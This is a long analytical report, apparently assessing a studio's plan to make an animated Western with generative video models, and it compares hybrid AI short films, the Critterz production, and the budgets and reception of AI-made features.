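**Changes in appearance.** A drawing of the lion from the front doesn't show the back of his waistcoat. When he turns round, the model has to invent it, and may invent something different in the next shot. *AnimationBench* found that most models had trouble keeping a character consistent from every angle. Even the best, Seedance 2.0, scored 76 out of 100 for appearance. A still at the turn would supply the missing view, as would a reference sheet showing the lion from several sides, if the model accepts one.

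Arcana could also train an adapter on the film's own artwork. The computing need not be expensive, since Xu and colleagues adapted a small version of Wan 2.1 on one workstation graphics card, with 20,000 short clips. But a model can learn only how the lion looks from drawings, so Arcana would need finished animation of him to teach it how he moves. Animators could make a few minutes of it first, then correct the model's early shots and add those to the training material during production.

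In an example from Li, Wang and colleagues, ToonComposer received a final sketch and the prompt "an old man turns back", and it made the man turn directly. When they added a sketch in the middle and kept the prompt, he picked up a piece of fruit before turning. Both versions end in the same pose, so only the extra drawing specified which movement the artist wanted.

Longer gaps leave more room for error. *Motion Prior Distillation in Time Reversal Sampling for Generative Inbetweening* (2026) shows results over a gap of 50 frames, about two seconds of film. An earlier method, which generates forwards from the first image and backwards from the last, often gave characters duplicate legs, or legs that disappeared and reappeared. The paper's method reduced these faults, but it still struggled when the last image contained an entirely new object. If the sheriff enters halfway through a shot, the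 artists should draw the moment he enters.

A motion guide can replace some of the extra drawings. In *Generative Inbetweening through Frame-wise Conditions-Driven Video Generation*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2024) match lines in the two images and calculate where those lines should be in every frame between them. The calculated lines can follow a straight or curved path, and they guide the video model along it. An artist can also draw the path directly. *MotiMotion* (2026) describes a system that accepts such paths, corrects them and proposes others, though its proposals sometimes go in the wrong direction. When the lion pulls his gun, an artist might take a few seconds to draw a line from holster to shoulder height, but that line would give the model little information about his wrist, face or mood.

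Generated movement can have the wrong timing. Tencent's HY team admits that AniMatrix still tends towards uniform movement because it was first trained on ordinary video, and that this weakens the holds and sudden accents of professional animation. The most direct remedy is to supply sketches at exact frames. Another is to supply a rough version of the scene in which simple 3D figures move at the right moments. *PrevizWhiz* (2026) uses this method to plan shots, and adds reference video for the characters' detailed movements. Editors can also drop or repeat frames in a finished clip. This takes little work but changes the timing of everything in the picture, so speeding up the lion's slow arm also speeds up his tail, even if the tail's timing was right.

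Faces are a particular problem for a film about "being seen for who you are". *AnimationBench* found that most models handled characters' distinctive expressions poorly, and that exaggerated ones were especially prone to errors. Close-up drawings of the face would help, particularly when the lion changes his mind. Filmed acting can supply the small movements between those drawings, as it did for *Kök Börü*, according to AnimationXpress. But a lion's muzzle and ears don't match an actor's face neatly, so an artist would probably still have to adjust the result.

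When none of this works, the usual fallback is to generate the shot again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Narrative Model for Highly Controllable Video Generation*, say that makers of short online dramas need 20 to 50 attempts for each usable shot. They cite unnamed production houses and are promoting a different approach. Good key drawings should reduce the number, but it still suggests that much of the work would go into repeated attempts.

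AniMatrix takes 57 seconds to make a five-second clip on a machine with eight Nvidia H20 chips, so one machine could generate 90 minutes of footage in about 17 hours. Making 20 to 50 attempts at each clip would take two to five weeks, which is very little for a feature film. But people would then have to watch 30 to 75 hours of footage, pick out the usable performances and decide what to redraw when no attempt worked.

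## Three short films that divide the work between artists and AI

Three animated shorts from 2026 turned such clips into complete stories. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind made *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* with a group of experienced animators. Higgsfield made *Kök Börü*, and a small Madrid studio, Contanimation, made *La triste figura*, about Don Quixote's attack on the windmills. In each film, people used their own drawings or performances to control a generative model, but the model did a different part of the work in each. A company that sells AI tools helped produce each film, and most of the published figures come from those companies or their partners.

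### Dear Upstairs Neighbors

In *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, noise from upstairs keeps Ada, a young woman desperate for sleep, awake, and she starts to hallucinate as she tries to imagine what is causing it. The director, Connie He, took the idea from her own noisy neighbours. She worked on *Inside Out 2* at Pixar, and Sundance Institute's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* page now lists her as an animation director and creative technologist at Google DeepMind, the company whose tools she used. Google previewed the short at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026. It later screened at the Tribeca Festival in New York, where No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* counted it among several recent hybrid films that had found some success at festivals and online.

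Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* is the most detailed account of the work. It is partly an advertisement for a Veo feature that Google sells to filmmakers, but it discusses what went wrong fairly openly.

Creative Bloq's *Why a former Pixar artist sees AI* confirms that human artists created every character design, storyboard and piece of concept art. He drew the storyboards, and the production designer, Yingzong Xin, designed Ada and her bedroom and painted the concept art. The bedroom has calm, cool colours. The hallucinations are rough and neon, and the most intense are close to abstract painting. He also painted abstract acrylics on paper, which the team scanned to train LoRAs like those in Cardoza's course.

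AI suited this style because paint that changes from frame to frame otherwise has to be painted by hand in every frame, and ordinary computer animation tends to look like computer animation whatever the designer wanted. He told Creative Bloq that traditional painting could technically do it, "but it would probably take you 10 years". That figure is a guess from a Google employee, but few studios would try to paint every frame by hand.

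The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) Google's image model, Imagen, and its video model, Veo, on the artwork. They needed only a few example pictures for each new visual idea. In Xin's drawings, Ada's puff of hair and messy bun are always part of her outline and never cover her face. A solid 3D model can't look that way from every angle, but Veo learned to create the effect by smoothly changing the shape of the hair as her head turned. A cartoon lion's mane might need to change shape in the same way.

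When the team gave only text prompts to a Veo model fine-tuned on Ada's appearance, the character looked like Ada, but Google calls her movement "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre". This suggests that using good drawings of the lion only to train a model on his appearance would not teach it how he should act. It is not a test of Arcana's method, though, because Arcana's stills would give a model far more information than a sentence does.

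The solution was to have animators make a rough version of each performance first. Ben Knight animated one scene in Maya with a simple 3D figure, and the researcher Andy Coenen used fine-tuned Veo models to turn it into the finished picture. Mattias Breitholtz preferred to draw, so he made rough 2D animation in TVPaint, a program for hand-drawn work, and the researcher Forrester Cole converted it frame by frame with Imagen. For an action scene, Steven Chao animated Ada and some blocky 3D effects. The researcher Ellen Jiang then worked with He to give them the expressionist look, using both Veo and Imagen.

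Google calls this video-to-video. The output follows the movement in the rough animation, and the team can adjust how closely. A common way to do this is to start from the rough clip mixed with some noise rather than pure noise, but Google has not described its own method. If Arcana worked this way, an animator would set the speed of the draw by moving a plain grey lion through the wind-up, the six-frame draw and the overshoot. The model would then add his fur, his waistcoat and the light on the pistol.

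People therefore still did the animation, while AI did much of the work that lighting, surfacing and rendering departments do in an ordinary computer-animated film. Arcana plans the reverse, using a model to generate the acting.

Even with this much guidance, no final shot came from a single generation. The team reviewed shots together in "dailies", as film crews usually do, and each shot went through several rounds of notes. To avoid starting again each time, the researchers built tools that changed only one region of a video. In one shot, which supervising animator Cassidy Curtis had roughly animated in Maya, Ada's hair had a weak outline. Researcher Erika Lu marked the area that needed more hair, and Veo added a tuft that moved with the rest of the shot. Veo also enlarged the finished shots to 4K, a resolution suitable for cinemas.

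One shot, Ada's hallucination of a howling dog, comes much closer to Arcana's plan. Xin made a painting and Veo animated it, with no rough animation to work from. The first result looked too photographic, and the fine-tuned Veo brought it closer to the film's style. The team then fed the video back through the model as they changed the dog's design and the painted effects around it, using Premiere, an ordinary editing program, along the way.

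So a model can move a painting well enough for a film by professionals. But a howling dog in a nightmare is easy to animate, because almost any howl would work. Google says text prompts could never have controlled the rhythm of Ada's sleepy fingers on a keyboard or the comic timing of her expressions, and the team relied on animators for those. A comedy about a gunslinger and his sidekick will have far more moments like Ada's than like the howling dog's.

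At least one production outside the AI companies has also used AI to change how an existing character looked. Hisko Hulsing's *Danse Macabre*, a European co-production, competed in 2026 at Annecy, the world's largest animation festival. According to Creative Bloq's *How Fusion Studio and expert compositing skills brought the striking animation*, the film's 3D character clashed with Hulsing's hand-painted backgrounds, so a 2D animator ran the character through Stable Diffusion, trained on Hulsing's art. Artists also drew over it by hand.

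Google has not published a crew total, a schedule or a cost. Its account and Sundance Institute name 12 people, including four animators and four researchers, but the full crew was larger. Curtis spent much of 2025 on the film. The researchers also invented tools as they went, so the project is a poor guide to what a studio would pay now. Arcana could buy some of those tools as finished products, but it would still need the animators.

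### Kök Börü

Higgsfield also relied on people for movement in *Kök Börü*, but it filmed them. The film is set in 15th-century Central Asia, where Ana, a nomad, loses her daughter to wolves in a blizzard. Years later, she sets out to confront a demon child raised by the wolves and discovers that the child is her daughter. Shakhnazar Borboev, Amina Ömirjan and Stepan Abramov directed the film, and Kazakh actors voiced it.

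Soul Cartoon, one of Higgsfield's own image tools, generated the first designs, and AnimationXpress reports that the artists refined them on drawing tablets. Because they began with a model's output, the artists had less control over the designs than Xin had over Ada's. The acting, though, came from the bodies and faces of filmed human performers, who did not need the suits that motion capture usually requires.

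That should work best for Ana. The wolves are more relevant to a film about a lion and a dog, but the article does not explain how their movement was created. If Arcana's lion walks upright and handles a pistol, an actor could supply much of his performance, but not the movement of his tail or ears. An actor would be much less help if the lion drops to all fours to chase someone.

Twelve people made the 15-minute film, including animators, writers, sound designers and colour artists. Higgsfield says the project took two weeks with its system, and that traditional production would have taken one to two years and cost $1 million to $2 million. These are promotional claims from the system's owner. The figures for traditional production are estimates, and Higgsfield has not said what it spent on the film. It is also unclear whether the two weeks include the writing, the filming of the actors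 or any early tests.

Fifteen minutes at 24 frames a second is 21,600 frames. To draw them all in two weeks, each of the twelve people would have had to finish about 129 frames every day, or 64 drawings if each stayed on screen for two frames. The writers and sound designers presumably had other work. So when AnimationXpress writes that artists refined the material "through traditional hand-drawn animation", it probably means that they redrew designs and selected images, and that the model made nearly all the frames.

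We don't know how many shots the team had to regenerate, so it is hard to tell whether two weeks is a realistic schedule or whether production went unusually well. Higgsfield has made a similar claim for a 95-minute feature, *Hell Grind*. In The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, Higgsfield's chief executive puts the cost at under $500,000, against about $50 million for a comparable traditional film.

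### La triste figura

The Don Quixote short is the closest of the three to Arcana's plan, because a model supplied the movement. According to Galán (2026), in *Magnific Originals debuta en la animación generativa con IA*, the directors, Guillermo Miranda and Javier de la Chica, began with a storyboard that Víctor Ponce drew by hand. They also had model sheets, drawings that fix a character's costume, proportions and expressions. An image model, Seedream 5 Pro, helped create the characters and other material, and a video model, Seedance 2.5, generated most of the shots from written prompts, mainly in Spanish. Galán mentions no rough animation or filmed acting.

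The artists on *The Furry Wild West* are supposed to do more of the design work than this, and their stills may constrain the movement more than Ponce's storyboard did. But if Arcana uses only a few stills per shot, they will leave a similar amount of the movement up to its model.

The finished film lasts 11 minutes and has 120 shots, which average five and a half seconds each. The team generated about 1,200 clips, or ten per shot. That is well below the 20 to 50 attempts that Chen and colleagues reported for online dramas, but still a lot of waste. Some clips had obvious errors, such as capes on the wrong side, doubled swords and windmill blades that bent as they turned, and the team had to discard and retry hundreds of takes. A Western is full of similar objects. The lion's holster has to stay on the same hip, and a second pistol should not appear when he draws the first.

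The directors gave up on AI voices because the ones they tested couldn't convey the drama or handle Cervantes's old-fashioned vocabulary. Voice actors Arturo Liberos and Juan Rabadán played Don Quixote and Sancho Panza instead. The team made this choice even though it had good reason to make AI look capable. *Don Quijote cabalga de nuevo a lomos de la inteligencia artificial* (González, 2026) names the AI platform Magnific as the film's producer, and Contanimation describes the short's series as a co-production with Magnific's film label. Carlos Bonito's score mixed ordinary composition with AI production.

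The directors are not entirely comfortable with what they are doing. Dean (2026), in *Two animators reveal the roles, risks and limits of making Don Quixote*, interviewed them about what AI still can't do and the unease it creates. In its manifesto, their studio calls this a new era for cinema and adds, "Whether it's a good one is still up to us." It also predicts that specialists will become generalists and technicians will become directors. That may be exciting for two people who already direct, but it is less appealing for someone who has spent twenty years learning to animate.

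The Uruguayan brothers Alejandro and Marcelo Damiani, who also made an AI short, are much angrier. Their film *Will*, made entirely with AI, won the top prize at an AI film festival in New York. In la diaria's *La IA les destruyó el negocio y ahora ganaron un festival* (2026), they said AI had wiped out their work in visual effects for advertising and forced them to break up a company of 30 employees. They now work longer hours for less money, and they work mostly alone because they find the new process almost impossible to divide among a team. They have no patience with people who offer to make an AI video for $100, which they think covers the software but not the filmmaker's time.

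That complaint applies to any low figure for an AI film, including Arcana's. It also helps explain why artists who didn't choose to use AI may stop using it. Next Lab Generation, a workshop for animation projects, required its teams to use Magnific and Quill, a program for drawing in virtual reality. Most "embraced VR but ditched AI", according to the headline of Cartoon Brew's *Next Lab Generation Required Filmmakers To Use Quill And Magnific*.

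Contanimation's production figures are more believable than Higgsfield's, although they also come from the makers. Reason Why's *Este corto sobre Don Quijote se ha creado con Magnific* (2026) reports that three people from the studio and seven collaborators took twelve weeks to get from storyboard to delivery. Galán says it took four months, but his dates, 1 July to 20 September, fit the twelve weeks. Nobody has published the cost.

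If all ten people had worked full time, the film would have taken 120 person-weeks, or about 11 for each minute on screen. The same calculation for *Kök Börü*, excluding the actors, gives 24 person-weeks, or 1.6 per minute. Filming a performance may well be quicker than prompting for one, but a sevenfold difference is large for two small crews with similar tools, so Higgsfield's two weeks probably leave out some of the work.

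### Who supplies the movement

Arcana's plan looks more unusual next to these films than it does next to a description of hybrid production in general.

| | *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* | *Kök Börü* | *La triste figura* | *The Furry Wild West*, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Artists | AI first, then artists by hand | Artists' model sheets, then AI | Artists |
| Movement | Animators, with exceptions such as the howling dog | Filmed performers | AI, from a storyboard and prompts | AI, between artists' stills |
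| What else AI added | The finished painted look | First layouts and finished images | Finished characters and images | Unclear |
| Work redone | Several rounds of notes on each shot | No figure | About 1,200 clips for 120 shots | Unknown |
| Crew | At least 12; no total | 12, plus performers | 10 | Not announced |
| Time | No total | Two weeks | 12 weeks | Not announced |
| Stated cost | None | None, only a comparison with $1–2 million | None | Under $10 million |
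| Source of the figures | Google, which sells the tools, and Sundance Institute | Higgsfield, which sells the tools | The makers, whose co-producer sells the tools | An unnamed insider, for the cost |

*Dear Upstairs Neighbors* has the strongest animation credentials of the three, and its team worked to keep animators in control of the movement. In *Kök Börü*, performers controlled it. Neither film can therefore show that a model can generate acting between two stills, which is what Arcana needs. *La triste figura* is better evidence for that, and so, on a small scale, is the howling dog. None of the three has a published cost to compare with the insider's figure.

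Their stories also suit the technology. Ada is hallucinating, and Don Quixote sees giants where there are windmills. According to Reason Why, Miranda and de la Chica chose to show the giants exactly as he experiences them. If a giant moves strangely, the audience can attribute it to the knight's imagination. The lion's town, however, has to seem solid and familiar from one scene to the next for the jokes about who is standing behind whom to work.

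### From 11 minutes to 90

A good short can show that a method produces watchable scenes and that a model can keep to a designed style, and it can reveal which mistakes a crew has to fix. It is much weaker evidence about how long a feature would take. As a rough estimate, a 90-minute film made at Contanimation's rate would have about 980 shots, need about 9,800 generated clips, and take the same ten people 98 weeks. That is about 980 person-weeks, or about 6% of the 16,500 that Pixar reportedly allows for a film.

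By that estimate, Arcana's claim of making a film for under a tenth of the usual cost looks quite reasonable, but multiplying crew size by schedule is a crude method. Animation Magazine quotes the makers of *The Quinta's Ghost*, a conventional short about the painter Goya, as saying that animation took three years and that nearly 100 people worked on the film. Multiplying those numbers gives around 15,600 person-weeks, almost as much work as a Pixar feature, which can't be right for a short. Most of the 100 must have worked on it for only part of that time. The Contanimation total could be too high for the same reason. It could also underestimate the work Arcana's film needs, because a family film in cinemas has to meet a higher standard than a free short on YouTube.

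Length also creates difficulties. In 2026 Autodesk, the software company that makes Maya, showed an AI demonstration film, *Robots of the Wild West*. One character sits down next to another at a table, but a shot or two later he is across the corner from her. Creative Bloq's *Autodesk's own AI film has a continuity error nobody could prompt away* reports that the team tried to correct this with new prompts, failed, and left the mistake in because starting again would have cost too much for a demo. Maurice Patel, an Autodesk executive, said that AI is "terrible at directed content". Autodesk has an interest in this view because it sells tools meant to give artists more control, but the error in its film supports his claim.

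One such error may be tolerable in a short, or the director can cut around it. With 980 shots, there would be many more chances for errors, and each new shot would have to match many more earlier ones. Patel also estimated that the prompts for a feature-length project can cost hundreds of thousands, presumably of dollars. That would be affordable on a budget of nearly $10 million. Finding the errors and deciding how to fix them would probably cost more, since people have to do it.

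Late changes may be the hardest part to learn about from a short. Suppose in the second year, with half the film finished, the director decides the lion's waistcoat should be red. In computer animation, artists can recolour the digital waistcoat and render the old shots again, and the lion will move exactly as before. If Arcana generates those shots again from recoloured stills, the model may also change parts of the performance that the director liked. Google's team could avoid much of this problem because it still had the animators' rough versions. Arcana could similarly use its approved clips to guide a video-to-video model, as Google did when it revised the dog.

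## Critterz, and the claim of a film for a tenth of the usual cost

The animated family film *Critterz* relied on OpenAI's video generator, Sora, but production took so long that Sora became unavailable before the film was finished. As with *The Furry Wild West*, artists draw the characters, a model makes them move, and the producers promise a fraction of a Hollywood budget.

### From a short to a feature

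*Critterz* began as a way to show off DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Chad Nelson and Nik Kleverov, of the Los Angeles company Native Foreign, pitched a mock nature documentary in which woodland creatures bicker with the narrator. OpenAI paid for the five-minute short, according to eWeek's *Hollywood’s Latest AI Experiment*, and it came out in April 2023. DALL-E supplied the look of the creatures and their forest, and animators then moved them with ordinary software. "All the video was traditional," Kleverov said in a June 2026 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *OpenAI’s Critterz blowback*. The team logged every change people made to the designs, and its lawyers used the log to obtain a US copyright.

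The feature reverses that division of labour. Kleverov, who is directing it, says artists now draw every character and setting by hand before a model animates them. Federation Studios' *AI-integrated animation ‘Critterz’ in production for UK's Vertigo Films* (2025) announced in September that production was under way. Observador's *OpenAI apoia filme de animação com IA com estreia prevista para Cannes* (2025) reports that Federation, a Paris company, was financing the film through its British subsidiary, Vertigo Films. The budget was "less than $30 million", and about thirty people were to finish the film in nine months instead of the usual three years, in time for the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026. Two of the writers of *Paddington in Peru* worked on the script.

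Early reports made OpenAI sound like an investor. Cartoon Brew wrote of a "major investment", but described a supply of tools and computing power. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles*, quotes a later statement that OpenAI is "neither the film's financier nor its producer", though Nelson, one of the producers, works there. If OpenAI gave the computing power away, that was a kind of subsidy, and the $30 million may leave out a cost that Arcana would have to pay.

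By May 2026 the crew had apparently shrunk. James Richardson, Vertigo's co-founder, said at Cannes that such a film would once have taken 300 people three years, and "we're doing it in nine months with 15 people". That would cut the labour from 900 person-years to about 11, little more than 1%, but $30 million is still 30% of a $100 million budget. It would also come to more than $2.6 million per person-year, far more than animators are paid. Either most of the money goes on other things, such as the voice cast and the music, or the 15 excludes many of the people involved, or the film will cost far less than $30 million.

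### The end of Sora

OpenAI gave little warning that it would drop Sora. On 12 March 2026 it added longer clips and high-definition output to the Sora API, which let other companies' software use the model. A week later it added an editor to the phone app, TechInformed reports. On 24 March it announced it was closing the whole service.

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explains that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. OpenAI said the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics instead. The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* puts the computing bill at about $1 million a day, for an app whose users had fallen from roughly a million to less than half that number.

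Even Disney, which planned to invest a reported $1 billion in a partnership with OpenAI, got almost no notice that Sora was shutting down. Its staff found out shortly after a joint meeting about Sora, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*. Kleverov, one of the first seven outside filmmakers to test Sora, learned of it at about the same time as the public.

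The model remained available through the API for six months after the announcement. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the end date for the app and 24 September for the API. Kleverov told Masters of Scale that "we could have finished the film with Sora if we wanted to", but he chose not to rely on a tool that would soon lose its support, especially since rival companies had called on the day of the announcement to offer theirs. Until then the film had used only OpenAI's tools. The team spent the time until May testing other models and rebuilding some of the material.

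The film missed its Cannes premiere. AGC Studios, which is selling the distribution rights, showed a mix of Sora footage and newer tests to buyers at the Cannes market.

Sora's closure may not fully explain the delay. Production was under way by early September 2025, so a nine-month schedule should have been about two-thirds complete when OpenAI announced the closure in March. Yet JoBlo's *Critterz* described the material going to Cannes as "first-look test footage", and in June Kleverov said that a "new official production" would need six to nine months. That is a long time to finish the last third of a film whose script and designs already existed. The team may have been able to reuse very little of its Sora footage, or it may already have been behind schedule in March.

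In May the producers were aiming to release the film in the first quarter of 2027 and were looking for a distributor and a new AI partner, according to Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026). Kleverov said a month later that production would not restart until they had found a partner. Even on the shorter schedule, they would have had to start by the end of September 2026 to finish by the end of March 2027. By early December there was apparently no public news of a partner or a restart. If work began then, the film would be ready between June and September 2027. Unless the team has already started without announcing it, it will probably miss the first-quarter target.

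### Depending on someone else's model

Kleverov responds to the risk by saying that a film can switch models. He doesn't want to build his own, because well-funded companies are already making them, and he thinks people who know how to use one model can learn another. When his team spends two or three months making an advertisement, it chooses its tools and keeps them to the end, which is much harder to do on a feature.

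If Arcana lost its model halfway through, it would still have the script, the voices, the artists' stills and any finished shots, but it would lose whatever it had fitted to that model. For example, a LoRA trained on pictures of the lion works only with the model it was made for, so Arcana would have to train another from the same pictures. The lion might also move differently with a new model. If he walked heavily for the first forty minutes and lightly after that, Arcana would have to correct the new shots or regenerate the old ones.

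Arcana is probably in a better position than *Critterz* was, because its website already offers models from several companies. It could protect itself further by using a model like Wan, whose published files let a studio keep a copy and run it on its own machines, but such a model may not be the best available. A supplier could also promise in a contract to keep a model running until the film is finished, though a supplier losing $1 million a day might prefer to break the contract and pay compensation.

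Changing models can also help. For an advertisement he made with an early version of Sora in 2024, Kleverov generated some shots about 1,000 times before getting a version worth repairing. He now needs five to ten attempts if he starts from a strong key frame. A studio that had kept its 2024 model for safety would have missed most of that improvement. His current figure is close to the ten clips per shot that Contanimation generated for its Don Quixote short, which is encouraging for a production whose artists will supply the key frames.

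### What cheaper animation can save

The unnamed insider's figure for *The Furry Wild West*, less than 10% of a typical $100 million budget, would be a much larger saving than the one *Critterz* promises. A simple calculation can test whether AI movement alone could produce it. Let *a* be the animation stage's share of the budget, and let *r* be the cost of that stage with AI as a fraction of its cost without. If nothing else changes, the film's new cost, as a fraction of the old, is

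1 − a(1 − r)

If animation takes 30% of a $100 million budget and AI halves its cost, the film costs 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 of the original budget, or $85 million. If AI animation were free, *r* would be zero and the film would still cost $70 million. Even then, the total would fall below $10 million only if animation had taken more than 90% of the original budget.

Studios rarely publish what they spend on each stage of a film. The best public figures are in *Le marché de l'animation en 2019* (Besson, Cheynet et al., 2020), a report from the CNC, France's national film agency. The 24 French-led animated features that the agency approved between 2015 and 2019 cost €352.4 million in total. The yearly figures for crew pay add up to €72.5 million, or 21% of the total. All pay, including that of writers and actors, comes to 35%.

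Animators are only part of a crew, so 21% may be too high for *a*. It may also be too low, because producers often hire outside studios to animate, and those costs presumably appear under other headings. The share varied from 11% in 2015 to 49% in 2017, and the CNC warns against inferring trends from so few films.

An official French scale for computer-animated works, reproduced by French Business Law, gives another estimate. It divides 100 points among the jobs. Animation gets 20, more than any other job, while modelling gets 10, storyboarding 9, and rendering and lighting 8. The points are weights and don't measure prices, but they are close to the CNC's crew figure.

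In Animaj's test, two animators using the company's AI tool needed about 29% of the time they took by hand, which suggests a possible value of about 0.29 for *r*. The table shows the cost of the film with that value and with free AI.

| What AI makes cheaper | Share of the original budget | Cost of the film if r is 0.29 | Cost of the film if AI is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation, by the French points | 20% | 86% | 80% |
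| All crew pay, French features 2015–2019 | 21% | 85% | 79% |
| Animation, in the example above | 30% | 79% | 70% |
| All pay, French features 2015–2019 | 35% | 75% | 65% |
| Everything from modelling to compositing, by the French points | 50% | 64% | 50% |

None of these results is anywhere near 10%. AI movement by itself can't explain the insider's figure, however good the model is.

### Which other costs would have to fall

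The last row of the table is probably the fairest test of Arcana's plan, because a video model that produces finished frames replaces several departments besides animation. Even if the model did all of these departments' work for free, the film would still cost half as much as before.

The other half includes writing, design, storyboarding and directing, which Arcana says people will still do, along with music and the final editing and sound. To bring the whole film under 10% of the usual cost, Arcana would have to cut this half by more than 80% as well. It could hire fewer people, employ them for less time or pay them less. It could also do without much of the management and office space that a big studio pays for.

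A small crew could make that large a difference. Pixar reportedly allows 16,500 person-weeks for a feature. At an assumed $4,000 each, including overheads, the labour comes to $66 million, though Pixar's real cost may well be higher. At Contanimation's rate of work, a 90-minute film would take about 980 person-weeks, or $3.9 million at the same weekly cost. Doubling that to reach cinema standard gives $7.8 million and leaves about $2 million for the voices, music, computing and everything else.

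A budget under $10 million is barely possible, and most of the saving comes from employing far fewer people. AI may make such a small crew possible, but the producers would still have to accept what that crew could finish. A director who wanted to rework the second act would soon use up the $2 million.

The voice cast could also use up the budget. Cartoon Brew writes that *Flow*, the Latvian film that won the Oscar for best animated feature, cost less to make than a major studio pays one A-list voice actor.

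### Two features from Higgsfield

Higgsfield, the company behind *Kök Börü*, has cut costs much further by making fully AI-generated films. Its 95-minute fantasy *Hell Grind* took two weeks to make, not counting the script, and cost about $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. The cost figures come from The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the newsletter continentalwire, and match what Higgsfield's chief executive has said publicly, so the company is probably the original source.

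*The Cully Hill Boys*, a crime caper released three months later, runs for nearly two hours. Higgsfield says it took a month to make and cost about $2 million. According to continentalwire's summary, The Guardian found it funny, whereas the characters in *Hell Grind* seemed able to show only one emotion in each 15-second shot.

The better film, *The Cully Hill Boys*, cost about $17,000 a minute, while *Hell Grind* cost about $5,000. Two films are too few to establish a trend, and Higgsfield has not published what the extra money paid for, but some of it may have paid for more attempts at each scene. The crew generated the film in segments of about 30 seconds, wrote a prompt of roughly 4,000 words for each with help from another AI, and then regenerated the scenes repeatedly. Nearly two hours of film would need about 240 such prompts, or almost a million words. A drawing could replace many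 of those words, for example by showing the lion with his ears back.

At the rate of *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 90-minute film would cost about $1.5 million. A budget near $10 million would leave Arcana more than $8 million beyond that for artists, actors and corrections. Computing will probably be a small part of that budget, since the $400,000 spent on it for *Hell Grind* is 4% of $10 million. Both films advertise Higgsfield's own tools, though, and an outside studio might have to pay more for the same computing.

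### A hundred million dollars compared with what?

The insider's $100 million is realistic for a big American production. Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?* puts the cost of Netflix's *KPop Demon Hunters* at an estimated $100 million. According to IBTimes UK's *Is 'Wildwood' Losing Money?*, the American studio Laika's stop-motion fantasy *Wildwood*, released in October 2026, also reportedly cost about $100 million.

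Laika's money paid for years of handwork by a large crew. Just over a thousand people worked on *Wildwood*, and main production began about five years before its release, according to CzechCrunch's *Ručně točený animák vznikal šestnáct let*. They made 233 puppets by hand, including a golden eagle that took 3,000 hours, and used no AI. If a thousand people had worked full time for five years, $100 million would have paid them only $20,000 a year each, so most of them must have spent much less time on the film.

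Most animated features outside Hollywood cost far less. *Le marché de l’animation en 2021* (Besson, Cheynet and colleagues, 2022) reports that French-led ones cost an average of €11.0 million between 2003 and 2021. A few expensive films raise that average. The two CNC reports list 20 animated features that the agency approved in 2019 and 2021, including co-productions led by other countries. Twelve of them had budgets below €8.5 million, which is $10 million at the exchange rate in Observador's report on *Critterz*.

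One of the 12 is a Western, *Calamity, une enfance de Martha Jane Cannary*, Rémi Chayé's film about the childhood of Calamity Jane. It had a budget of €7.96 million, or about $9.4 million. Prices have risen since 2019, so the same film would probably cost somewhat more than $10 million now. Still, Chayé's crew made an animated Western for roughly the budget Arcana has in mind, before generative video models were useful for making features.

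Filmmakers can spend even less if they plan for it. *Moonfish*, an 89-minute science-fiction drama, premiered at the 2026 Venice Film Festival. Lang (2026), in *Daniel Zvereff On 'Moonfish,' A Quiet Animation Standout*, reports that Zvereff, the director, and two other animators finished about ten minutes a month for nine months, on what Lang calls a micro budget. *Critterz* promised the same schedule with five times as many people, although Lang counts only the animators. Zvereff wrote the script knowing he might have to make the film alone. It has one grieving astronaut on an asteroid, and the camera mostly stays still. Lucy Liu is in the voice cast, so a small film can sometimes get a well-known actor.

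A comedy about a gunslinger and his sidekick can't rely on stillness as much. It needs chases, crowds and fast physical jokes, which take many drawings or a lot of computer animation. AI could make a real difference here by giving Arcana's $10 million film movement that its crew could not otherwise afford. But the insider's comparison with $100 million makes sense only if the film looks and plays like one that cost that much. If it looks like a good French film made for €8 million, Arcana will have saved very little.

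## How the Academy and cinemagoers received two AI-made features

Arcana will need people to accept *The Furry Wild West* as an animated film and pay to see it, however little it costs to make. Two fully AI-generated features reached cinemas in late 2026. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, refused to consider *Gods Don't Give Gifts* as animation. *Sanxingdui: Future Past* opened across China but played to almost empty cinemas.

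### Gods Don't Give Gifts

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* tells four dark science-fiction stories about a world where minds can move between bodies. Its director, Zack London, worked as an illustrator for more than ten years before he took up AI, and has 1.4 million YouTube followers as Gossip Goblin. The producer is Fable Studio, an AI company that once generated unauthorised episodes of *South Park*. The film opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, so there are no box-office figures yet. A wider release will follow in January.

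Generative AI made every image, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*, while people supplied the voices and music. London wrote the script. ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech*, a report by Czech public television, also mentions human editing and elaborate collections of visual references. But the crew had no conventional animation team. Xataka's *La primera película hecha con IA no participará en los Oscar* explains that models generated both the characters' looks and their movement, using many references from the crew.

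London told CBS News that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team spent a year working 60-hour weeks. If all 31 had done so, the total would be about 1,600 person-weeks, or 2,400 at an ordinary 40 hours. Those 2,400 weeks are about 15% of what Pixar reportedly allows for a feature, and two and a half times the estimate for a 90-minute film at Contanimation's rate. At the $4,000 a week assumed earlier for Pixar, they would cost nearly all of a $10 million budget. The true total is probably lower, because few productions keep everyone for the whole year. Even so, the comparison suggests that scaling up from a short is an unreliable way to estimate the labour for a feature.

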